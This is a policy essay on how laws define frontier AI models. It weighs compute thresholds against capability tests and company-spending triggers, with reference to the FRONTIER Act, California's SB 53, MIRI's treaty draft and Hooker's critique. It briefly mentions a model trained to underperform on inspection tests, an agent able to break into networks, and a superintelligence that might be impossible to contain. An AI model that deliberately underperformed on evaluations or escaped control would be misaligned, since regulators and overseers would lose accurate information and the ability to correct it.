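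Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that workplace and chemical accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. Even under workplace-safety law, the government can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer first. He wants the government to be able to block first, with a quick court challenge afterward. He concedes that officials might abuse this power or threaten to.

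Cimino's worry about abuse is reasonable, since a Secretary of Commerce could use an emergency order to punish a company for other reasons. The FRONTIER Act limits that risk with short expiry dates, written findings and court review, none of which requires leaving a dangerous model available in the meantime. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act's on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Quartz (2026) reported that the June framework treated AI-accelerated AI development as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, but that category isn't among the draft's three grounds for blocking a model.

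### Two invented models

Suppose one company trains an agent with 4 x 10^25 FLOP, and the agent can break into well-defended networks without human help. Another company trains a model with 3 x 10^26 FLOP, but because much of the data was poor, the model writes passable text and loses track of any task longer than a few minutes. Each company earned $6 billion over three years and spent $12 billion on AI, so both are large enough for every duty in either bill.

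Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the agent isn't a frontier model, so its developer doesn't have to report on it, have it audited or hire a verifier to examine it. The Secretary can't issue an emergency order against it either, because those orders apply only to frontier models. The Under Secretary can't lower the threshold to cover it. If the developer used another 7 x 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 x 10^26 FLOP and all the duties would apply, even if the extra training had barely improved the agent.

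The weak model is well above the threshold, so its developer must publish a framework, pay for yearly audits and retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months. These duties continue even though the verifier keeps finding little cause for concern.

Anthropic's draft would have an evaluator assess both models. The evaluator would find nothing to report about the weak one. The agent is harder to assess, because the evaluator has to decide whether its hacking ability amounts to an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. The developer would reply that it monitors its users, blocks suspicious requests and knows of no planned attack. If the evaluator reported the agent anyway, the Commerce Department would still have to convince a judge.

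A capability test can show that an agent is able to break into a hospital's network, but not that anyone is about to use it for that. Both bills make the final step depend on imminence, so the Secretary or the judge would have to assess that separately, even if the capability test were perfect.

For these two models, the FRONTIER Act has the wrong screen and Anthropic's draft has a weak second stage. Congress could combine the better part of each: a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a strict size condition, licensed verifiers, and emergency orders that a court reviews afterwards. It would also need to add a way to remove the weak model from coverage.

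### Tiers keyed to autonomy

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes sorting AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He counts a system as strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks in the real world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best.

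The duties grow with the number of properties in which a system is strong. If it is strong in one, its training is unrestricted, though some uses may need a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. If it is strong in two, the developer must register the training with a national authority and get a safety case and independent audits approved before deployment. If it is strong in all three, the authority must approve a safety and security plan before training starts, and deployment requires stronger guarantees, including an off-switch that nobody can remove.

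At its top level, the scheme uses compute to set a ban. Nobody could train a system on more than 10^27 FLOP, or run one at more than 10^20 FLOP per second, until countries agreed to lift the cap. The running limit is roughly the combined peak speed of 320,000 A100 chips.

This reverses the usual arrangement, because it sorts systems by ability and bans some outright based on compute. The hypothetical agent, at only 4 x 10^25 FLOP, would need advance approval if it was also a strong general model, while the weak model at 3 x 10^26 FLOP would have few duties or none. That ordering is much more sensible than the FRONTIER Act's.

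Aguirre's proposal attaches duties to training, before the system has the abilities that trigger them. The authority would have to rely on the developer's forecast, and a developer that expected a mediocre system could begin training without approval. The highest permitted tier also no longer separates the leading general-purpose agents from one another, because all of them would now belong in it. Aguirre gave GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy, whereas GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person a week.

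The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, addressed the forecasting problem in its April 2024 model bill, the *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act*. The bill sorted systems into four levels of concern, from low to extremely high, and required a federal permit for the upper levels. A system's training compute determined its provisional level. Developers then had to test the system during training, and if it performed like one from a higher level, they had to stop and apply for the permit. A developer could therefore start training on an honest but wrong forecast, but had to correct it before finishing. The drawback is that an expensive training run may sit idle while an agency reviews the application.

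### The bills of late 2026

By December 2026, Trahan had a revised FRONTIER Act, and there were two other proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden stronger state laws, but none of these three would. Obernolte, who led the July version with Trahan, isn't formally a sponsor of the new one.

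The revised FRONTIER Act still relies on independent verifiers and has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators would test models against government standards before release and before internal use.

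The SAFE AI Act is also, according to Hashim and colleagues, the first bill to directly address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs" to their development. Compute is the most obvious input, so a regulator could limit it to slow a company down, as well as use it to choose which models to test. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months.

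## The case for letting compute alone settle the duties

A law can omit the capability test and base a developer's duties on training compute alone. Supporters of this approach accept that a compute threshold will misclassify some models, but they think judging each model individually would be worse. Most countries set a voting age for similar reasons. Some 16-year-olds know more about politics than some 60-year-olds, but hardly anyone wants officials to test voters, because age is easy to check and an examiner could cheat.

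One advantage of relying on compute alone is that a developer knows its legal status before it spends anything. Suppose a company plans a model with 300 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, which takes 3.6 x 10^25 FLOP, followed by 2 x 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total of 5.6 x 10^25 FLOP would cost about $40 million at the prices Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the company knows in advance that the law won't apply. If its duties depend on a capability test, the company finds out after spending the $40 million, and may then need security or staff it hadn't budgeted for.

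A compute threshold also protects small developers, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for companies of any size. A hypothetical bill of $2 million a year for lawyers and auditors would be 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 40 percent for one with $5 million. If capability tests alone determined which companies had duties, the smaller company would have to pay for a test just to learn that it was exempt.

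A compute threshold protects small laboratories only if it is set high enough. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks again criticized the 10^25 threshold on November 30, adding that richer laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than small ones. The leading models, at around 10^27 FLOP, are a hundred times above that threshold. Sacks's objection is to the threshold's level, and raising it would largely meet that objection.

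Finally, a compute threshold leaves officials little to decide. When evaluators disagree about whether a model is dangerous, an official who dislikes its developer can rely on the evaluator who says it is. Anyone who shares Anthropic's worry about governments abusing emergency powers has a reason to favor a rule that applies equally to a president's friends and enemies.

### California's definition

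Davis Polk (2025), a law firm, describes SB 53 as the first American legislation to define the frontier models it covers by a minimum amount of compute. The California Department of Technology reproduces the law's three definitions:

- A *frontier model* is a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose one, that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train.
- A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who has used or intends to use that much compute on it.
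- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so the company in the example has to add its two phases together. Because the definition includes integer operations, a developer can't escape it by switching to them.

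Under the second definition, a company that intends to train a model with 3 x 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day of training. On its plain wording, the definition leaves out a start-up that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it with a little compute of its own.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the duties of each tier of developer. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model it releases, covering details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework,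 publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

This law still requires large developers to describe, in their frameworks, how they test whether a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe. But no test result moves a developer from one tier to another. A developer must produce the same documents even if its model turns out to be harmless, and the law requires nothing for a model trained with 5 x 10^25 operations, even if that model turns out to be dangerous.

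California's legislators gave the compute threshold a larger role while amending the bill. To meet opponents' concerns, they excluded foundation models below the threshold and raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million. The law encourages but does not require developers to report critical incidents involving smaller models. Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

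The committee calls SB 53 "very light-touch", which makes its crude compute threshold easier to defend. A developer covered by mistake loses some staff time and has to publish a few documents. Heim and Koessler, who want capability tests to determine the heavier duties, would also attach duties this light directly to compute. SB 53 is therefore weak evidence that compute alone could determine heavier duties, such as months of delay or limits on who may use a model.

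### New York and Illinois

Two other states have adopted California's definition, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold for the strictest duties | How the definition changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year | Legislators excluded smaller models and raised the revenue figure |
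| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California's | Same as California's | Amendments in March 2026 removed a $100 million minimum for compute cost and the coverage of distilled models |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California's | Same as California's | Illinois matched the existing definition |

New York's amendments removed coverage of distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model. Distillation can pass on much of the stronger model's ability for a fraction of the compute, so a rule that covers distilled models reaches some dangerous ones that a compute threshold misses. But applying such a rule requires someone to work out where a model's training data came from. Without that coverage, developers can apply New York's rule with one calculation that is valid in three states.

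### The yearly review

Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to review all three definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and to recommend to the Legislature whether and how to change them. The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and align with a federal definition as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53.

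The other three criteria concern how a definition works in practice. The department must consider:

- whether people can tell before they train or deploy a model that the definition will apply to them, with earlier determinations preferred;
- how complicated it is to tell, with simpler determinations preferred;
- whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer.

A compute count is available early, takes little more than a multiplication, and can be checked against the chip supplier's records. A capability test can't be run until the model is trained, and it takes weeks of skilled work. Checking its result also requires access to the model.

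Revenue meets the three criteria just as well as compute does, though. A company knows its revenue for the previous year before it starts training, and an auditor can confirm the figure. The criteria are a strong argument against defining frontier models by test results, but they are no reason for California to prefer compute to company size.

They also leave out whether the definition picks out the dangerous models. The section tells the department to keep the definition of "frontier model" aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which are not necessarily the dangerous ones. If the leading models reach 10^28 operations, a model trained with 2 x 10^26 will be far behind the frontier. The department could then recommend exempting it, even if it can still help someone build a weapon. The section doesn't forbid a definition based on capability, but three of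 the five things the department must consider would count against one.

The department stopped taking public comments on June 1, 2026. In August, the entry for *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in the state's register of agency reports listed no recommendations as filed. In November, the governor's office announced proposals for mandatory standards and shutdown powers in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but these came from a separate process. Newsom had asked for them in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which doesn't include the definition of a frontier model among its four topics. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, still counts the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California has to make.

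### How a fixed number ages

The main objection to putting a number in a statute is that it stays fixed while the technology changes. When the Biden administration chose 10^26 in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. The think tank sees little technical basis for the figure and expects it to cover more and more models that are far from the frontier, while missing models that reach the same abilities with less training.

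*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* quantifies the first of these failures. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and 2 were above 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above the lower threshold and 81 above the higher one, though the ranges are wide. The number of models added should rise each year.

The forecast starts from the total compute available for AI, which is projected to grow about fourfold a year. It allocates 40 percent of that total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. It then divides the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when most training compute went to the largest models.

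The forecast could be too low or too high. The underlying database contains only notable models, so it misses some that a law would cover, but the forecast also counts models released only in China, which European and American rules wouldn't reach. The number of models above 10^26 also seems to have grown slowly at first, since Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that there were only three. That estimate is weak evidence against the forecast, because it may leave out models whose developers disclose too little for outsiders to work out the compute.

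A large number of models would burden California less than it would burden a regulator that had to test each one, because SB 53's heaviest duties fall on companies, and only on those with large revenues. If 81 models came from, say, 12 such companies, the state would have 12 safety frameworks to read and a short report on each model.

Supporters of relying on compute alone say a legislature could keep the threshold from becoming outdated by indexing it to the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast that a threshold at a tenth of that run's compute would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35.

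Indexing the threshold damages the advantage that made compute attractive. The company planning its run of 5.6 x 10^25 FLOP could no longer be sure of its status, because that would depend on what its rivals trained in the meantime, and rivals keep their plans secret. A regulator could fix most of this by announcing a threshold each January and keeping it for the year.

The other reply is to revise the threshold regularly. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, presents SB 53's yearly review as the answer to more and more developers crossing the threshold. That is optimistic, because any change to which developers are covered needs a new law. An earlier version of the bill let the state's Attorney General make such changes by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with recommendations from the Department of Technology.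 A recommendation made in January 2027 would probably not take effect before 2028. If algorithmic progress keeps doubling the effectiveness of compute every nine months, the same amount of training compute will by then achieve about two and a half times as much as when the recommendation was made.

The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but that power helps only if the Commission uses it. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. This would keep the definition from going out of date, but developers would lose the plain number and most of the certainty it gives them.

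### Limits between rival states

SB 53 attaches light duties to a compute threshold. Compute alone also makes sense at the opposite extreme, where the rule is a ban and the parties don't trust each other. If the United States and China agreed not to build models above some level of ability, each would have to let the other's inspectors test its best models, which both regard as secrets. Either could also train a model to underperform on the test. Counting chips and the hours they run requires much less trust, though it has its own difficulties.

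The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an international agreement of this kind to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until someone can build it safely. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A run at the upper limit costs around a million dollars. That limit is a thousandth of Anthony Aguirre's proposed cap and about a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 x 10^24 FLOP.

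MIRI's researchers say they would ideally limit capabilities directly. They use compute instead because nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and a sufficiently dangerous one might then be impossible to contain. They admit that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take either. They compare this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard.

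The argument depends heavily on how bad the worst case is. If a single mistake could kill everyone, a limit may be justified even if it also blocks thousands of harmless models, and a test after training is no use. Someone who expects serious but recoverable harms, such as a large cyberattack, has much less reason to give up every model above 10^24 FLOP. On that view, a rule that waits for test results would prevent much of the harm while blocking far fewer models.

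A low limit is also harder to check. MIRI acknowledges that 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips working on 10^24. The draft calls for monitoring clusters larger than 16 H100s, a common data-centre chip, but the researchers doubt that anyone can reliably find clusters that small. They are somewhat reassured that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach the upper limit. One reader of the proposal replied that superintelligence might take only 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, in which case no compute limit could be enforced.

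*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the *share* of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable, using workload records that auditors could check. Such a limit doesn't become outdated as training runs grow, but auditors would have to establish what each chip was working on as well as how long it ran.

MIRI's answer to ageing thresholds is more drastic than indexing or yearly review. Its proposed agreement allows the limits to change, but it also restricts research into better algorithms, so that 10^24 FLOP won't produce much more ability in later years than at the start. Monitored training runs could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement took effect. The researchers expect it to take effect in one or two years, and they cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year.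 By then, a run at the limit could match one that needs between 3 x 10^24 and 9 x 10^24 FLOP today. After that, the limit would correspond to about the same ability only as long as inspectors could stop people from finding better methods, which is much harder than counting chips.

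## The case for dropping compute in favour of tests or company size

Two-stage regimes and compute-only rules both start with a count of FLOP. Some critics would drop the count and judge models only by what they can do. Others would stop sorting models and instead regulate the companies that build the most advanced ones.

### Hooker's critique

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), computer scientist Sara Hooker called the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 shortsighted and likely to fail. In her view, a threshold makes sense only if risk rises noticeably near it, and neither the Biden order nor the EU's AI Act gave a reason for its number. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorized private data, do grow with a model's size, but they already occur in models far below either threshold.

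Hooker also thinks the relationship between compute and ability is changing too fast for any fixed threshold. Developers can get the same performance from less training by removing duplicates and junk from the training text. They can also improve a small model by training it on a strong model's outputs, or improve a finished model by giving it a search engine, other tools and more time to reason, without adding much to the training compute. Some models accept whole books as input, so a user could supply sensitive biological data that the developer left out of training. A new architecture (the basic design of the network) could invalidate every earlier estimate of what a model trained with 10^26 operations can do.

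Much of Hooker's evidence about small models comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Over two years, the average score of the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent, and more and more of the larger models scored worse than the best small one. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it sorts models by parameter count, and a model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train. By the standard formula, training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 x 10^23 FLOP, while training 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes 4.2 x 10^23. If the smaller model scored higher, ranking the two by compute would have put them in the right order.

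Her complaint about loopholes is stronger. Some models send each input to only a few of their many parts, and the rules didn't specify whether to count the training of every part or only the active ones. They also didn't cover a product that chains several modest models together. The Biden order's lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological data, so a developer could avoid it by keeping that data just under half of the total. Meanwhile, a biology model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the threshold sixfold but showed no clear sign of being more dangerous than its predecessors.

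Hooker would keep the compute count, but only as one part of a risk index that also includes benchmarks for the dangers governments say they care about and some measure of general performance. Regulators would then audit the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, perhaps ranking biology models separately from general-purpose ones. The cut-off would adjust automatically, like the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60 percent of median income. Hooker expects a predictable number of audits each year, which would help new government institutes build expertise.

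The number of audits wouldn't be very predictable. Auditing the top 5 percent would mean 20 audits if there were 400 models and 200 if there were 4,000, so adding many trivial models would put mediocre ones in the top 5 percent. The index also requires benchmark scores for every model to identify that group.

### What later evidence did to her premises

Hooker was right about inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs. In September 2024, two months after her essay, OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it has more time to reason. The much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recount in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that either mini model crossed 10^26 FLOP.

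*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that extra inference could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as the ones above it. But it adds that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it, because the gains level off until researchers find better methods. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in feedback titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, write that with the same inference compute, a model with more training compute tends to do better.

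The leaderboard results show newer small models overtaking older large ones, which is a good reason not to leave a 10^26 threshold in a statute for ten years. But they don't show that compute fails to rank models of the same generation. Transformer points out that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Someone who only wants to know which of this year's models to examine first can accept nearly everything Hooker wrote about small models and still use training compute to decide.

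Another of Hooker's premises is out of date. In 2024 she could fairly worry that the American threshold was "decorative", but several models have since crossed it.

Legislators have closed some loopholes. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But Ball and Ramakrishnan describe several cases that remain hard to settle. A training run may crash and restart from a saved copy, and the law would have to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. A model may keep learning from its users after release, so that its training never ends. Or a developer may use a covered model to invent a more efficient architecture, then train a successor that stays below the threshold. States could treat such cases differently, so the same model might count as a frontier model in one state but not in another.

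### Standards for release

AI researcher Joshua Achiam argued in 2026 for technical standards on release in place of FLOP thresholds. Product-safety law has a simple version of this idea. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that American law limits lead to 100 parts per million in any accessible part of a children's product. The limit applies regardless of the factory's size. It works partly because a lead test is cheap and gives a clear result. A toy's lead content also stays the same however a child plays with it, whereas a model's abilities can grow when a user connects it to new tools.

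A standard that applies only on release would also miss any model that its developer keeps for internal use or that someone steals first.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a version of California's SB 1047, passed by the state Senate in May 2024, that included a trigger based on ability. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators later replaced this second clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million. The clause would have covered models trained with less compute as methods improved, whereas the cost minimum excludes more large models as chips get cheaper. The clause still relied on a compute figure to set its performance standard.

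### Which models, and who pays?

Anyone who wants to regulate models by capability alone has to say which of the many thousands of released models to test, because a rule that covers only dangerous models gives regulators no way to choose.

Benchmarks are the most promising answer. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, wants a model to count as frontier if it scores high enough on any one of a set of benchmarks that the Commerce Department chooses and updates. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a model as frontier if its benchmark performance is within a year of the state of the art, so the bar rises as the best models improve, without anyone revising the definition. Automatically scored benchmarks cost far less than weeks of expert testing, and many developers already run them for their own purposes.

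A quick benchmark that selects models for closer examination is still a screen. A regime built on one has two stages, much like OpenAI's current framework, with the benchmark replacing the FLOP count. It would catch some small models that a compute threshold misses, but developers couldn't be sure before training a model whether it would be selected. King would keep the compute threshold and add benchmarks, which avoids most of this trade-off.

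Under self-assessment, each developer would decide whether its own model was dangerous enough for the law to apply, which would cost the government almost nothing. *The California Report* cites an earlier New York AI law as a sign that a law may fail when companies alone decide whether it covers them. If a company stays silent, outsiders can't tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law. A worse problem, raised by Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under the law. The public currently depends on developers for much of what it knows about these dangers.

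Arnold and Bernardo suggest an exemption process that would reverse this incentive, because developers would have to look for evidence to get an exemption. The law would cover a model by default, and its developer could apply to be exempted, for instance by showing that after months of use the model hasn't materially added to a particular risk. Depending on the stakes, the developer could attest to this itself, hire a certifier or ask a regulator. The FRONTIER Act, which keeps harmless models under the same duties indefinitely, could use such a process. The process would still need a rule for which models the law covers by default, and Arnold and Bernardo would use compute for that.

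Regulators could also count users, and require developers with more than a set number to register and submit to testing. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and how many individual users it has, when deciding if it poses systemic risk. Counting users makes sense for accidents, because a fault in a popular model affects many people at once, but much less sense for weapons, because one user may be enough to cause the harm. A model also has no outside users before release or while it is used only internally, and the developer of a model that anyone can download may not know how many people run it.

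The FRONTIER Act makes the largest developers pay for testing, which they can afford. Without any limit on size or compute, small developers or taxpayers would have to pay too. An earlier draft of the act would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If a thorough examination cost $250,000 (an invented figure), the whole sum would pay for 400 examinations a year, which is plenty for the leading models but far too few to cover the rest.

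*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) takes Hooker's criticisms seriously but replies that cost and compute may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well. It sees almost no downside in requiring developers above a compute threshold to register, but calls for weighing costs and benefits more carefully before restricting how models may be deployed. Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because capability thresholds supplement compute thresholds. Hooker's own index is close to their position, since it includes compute and ends in an audit.

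### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should apply to large AI developers as companies, whatever models they are training, instead of using compute or capability to decide what it covers. Ball is a policy writer who joined the White House science office after co-writing their paper, and Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar.

Ball had been moving towards this view for some time. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he accepted compute thresholds as a temporary way to get the leading laboratories to talk to the government, but expected them to fail as a basis for any rule that imposed real costs on developers.

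Ball and Ramakrishnan offer research spending as an example of a trigger. The law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only spending on broadly trained, general-purpose models would count, so the law wouldn't cover a bank that spent $1 billion on fraud detection. Legislators could choose a different sum, or count only spending on compute.

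Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and pharmaceuticals. Little that a drug company does after shipping a pill can make that pill more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if it manages its affairs badly, so regulators supervise the whole bank. They think AI developers are more like banks, because their models change constantly and depend on the company's security, software and staff.

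Several of their examples are hard for any rule about individual models to cover:

- A foreign government steals an unpublished training method and uses it to build powerful models of its own.
- An employee sabotages the systems that a developer relies on for safety.
- A developer runs hundreds of small models together, none of which crosses a threshold.
- A developer uses a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets and never releases it.
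- A capable agent lacks dangerous biological knowledge, but a weaker model belonging to the same company has it, and the two work together.

The last example is a problem for capability tests as well as for compute. Evaluators could test both models separately and pass both.

Regulating the company also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. If a law requires a report with each new model, someone has to decide whether a week of extra fine-tuning makes an old model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems it is training, storing or running. The reports would also explain how the company looked for them. It would report sooner if it made a decision likely to raise a model's abilities sharply or add a serious risk, whether or not it called the result a new model. The law could also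 require a company to publish a description of how each of its public models should behave, and one document could cover them all.

The trigger doesn't determine how strict the duties are. The two write that it could lead to anything from disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face, with risk officers and outside auditors in between. They take no position on how strict the duties should be.

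### Rich laggards and cheap newcomers

A company might split itself into several smaller ones, each spending $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer convincingly that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick in banking, bankruptcy and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. Only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, so a sudden split would be easy to spot.

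The objection about harmless companies is more serious. *The California Report* cautions against ordinary measures of company size, which can cover huge firms that are only trying AI out, while a limit based on staff numbers could miss Anthropic or OpenAI. Counting only AI research spending solves most of that, but it doesn't help a company that spends $2 billion and still produces poor models. Regular disclosure would do that company little harm, because it could report that it found nothing alarming. But if its duties included inspectors and long delays, it would reasonably ask for a way to show that its models can't do anything dangerous, and the regulator would need a capability test to check.

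Ball and Ramakrishnan have the most trouble with small developers that build dangerous models cheaply. *The California Report* gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer whose models became hugely influential. If dangerous abilities spread to many small developers, a spending threshold will miss most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest companies will still pose special risks that need their own rules. They admit that they have no very good answer for the other developers. They mention a separate regime for the next tier of firms, heavy investment in protecting infrastructure from attack, and limits on who may possess powerful models, though they think such limits would threaten personal liberty.

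Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute to company size because, they argue, the special risks of advanced models come from the models themselves, while the developers vary considerably. Their argument holds for a model that can design a pathogen, but much less for a stolen training method or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

Some investors would base thresholds on revenue instead of spending. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that thresholds based on training cost or compute won't protect small companies. The venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has an obvious interest. Revenue would protect small companies better, but it measures sales, and a laboratory can build something dangerous before it has any customers. King wants to close this gap in the FRONTIER Act's top tier by letting either high revenue or high spending qualify a developer,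 instead of requiring both.

### Spending as a screen

Research spending is a screen. It is easy to measure and picks out a few developers for closer attention, but it doesn't show whether their models are dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan more or less agree, since they write that using a proxy "is, in itself, no objection". They consider a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP brings the whole company under the law, and call it a sensible intermediate step. In a footnote, they allow that a clearly dangerous ability might itself trigger duties, if legislators write the rule cautiously.

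Spending and compute thresholds each miss cases that the other would catch. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million. At that price, fourteen runs would cost $980 million, just under the $1 billion spending trigger. Salaries and failed experiments would take up much of a real budget, but a company spending $500 million a year could still train one or two models at that scale without coming under the law.

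As chip prices fall, the same money buys more computation, so a fixed FLOP threshold covers more small developers each year, while a fixed spending threshold misses increasingly powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates. They may be right, but missing powerful models is a more dangerous error than covering small developers.

The table applies four triggers to five invented developers. The first four have dangerous models and the last has a harmless one.

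| Developer and model | More than 10^26 FLOP | High benchmark score | 10,000 business users | $1 billion a year on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company selling a hacking agent trained with 4 x 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rich company using a model of 2 x 10^26 FLOP only internally | Yes | Only if the company runs the benchmark and reports the score | No | Yes |
| Start-up with $200 million, releasing a model of 2 x 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Not at first | No |
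| Newcomer with $10 million, giving away a model of 4 x 10^24 FLOP | No | Only if somebody tests it | Nobody can count them | No |
| Rich company selling a weak model of 3 x 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | Perhaps | Yes |

A law that applied above *either* the compute threshold or the spending threshold would cover the first three developers. It would also cover the weak model, whose developer could use a capability test to escape the heavier duties. The newcomer would stay outside, and its model would be found only if someone ran a benchmark on it. The AI Act gives part of the job of finding such models to a scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to a risky model of any size.

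## Whether training compute still tracks capability

A compute screen fails if many dangerous models fall below its threshold. Nobody has published a list of dangerous models with the training compute each one used, so most of the evidence is about general ability. It covers whether the models trained with the most compute are still the most capable, and how quickly developers learn to get the same ability from less compute.

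### Compute and benchmark scores

The best public data come from Epoch AI. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* compares models' estimated training compute with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. On a set of hard mathematics problems, they rose by about 17 points, though with much more scatter.

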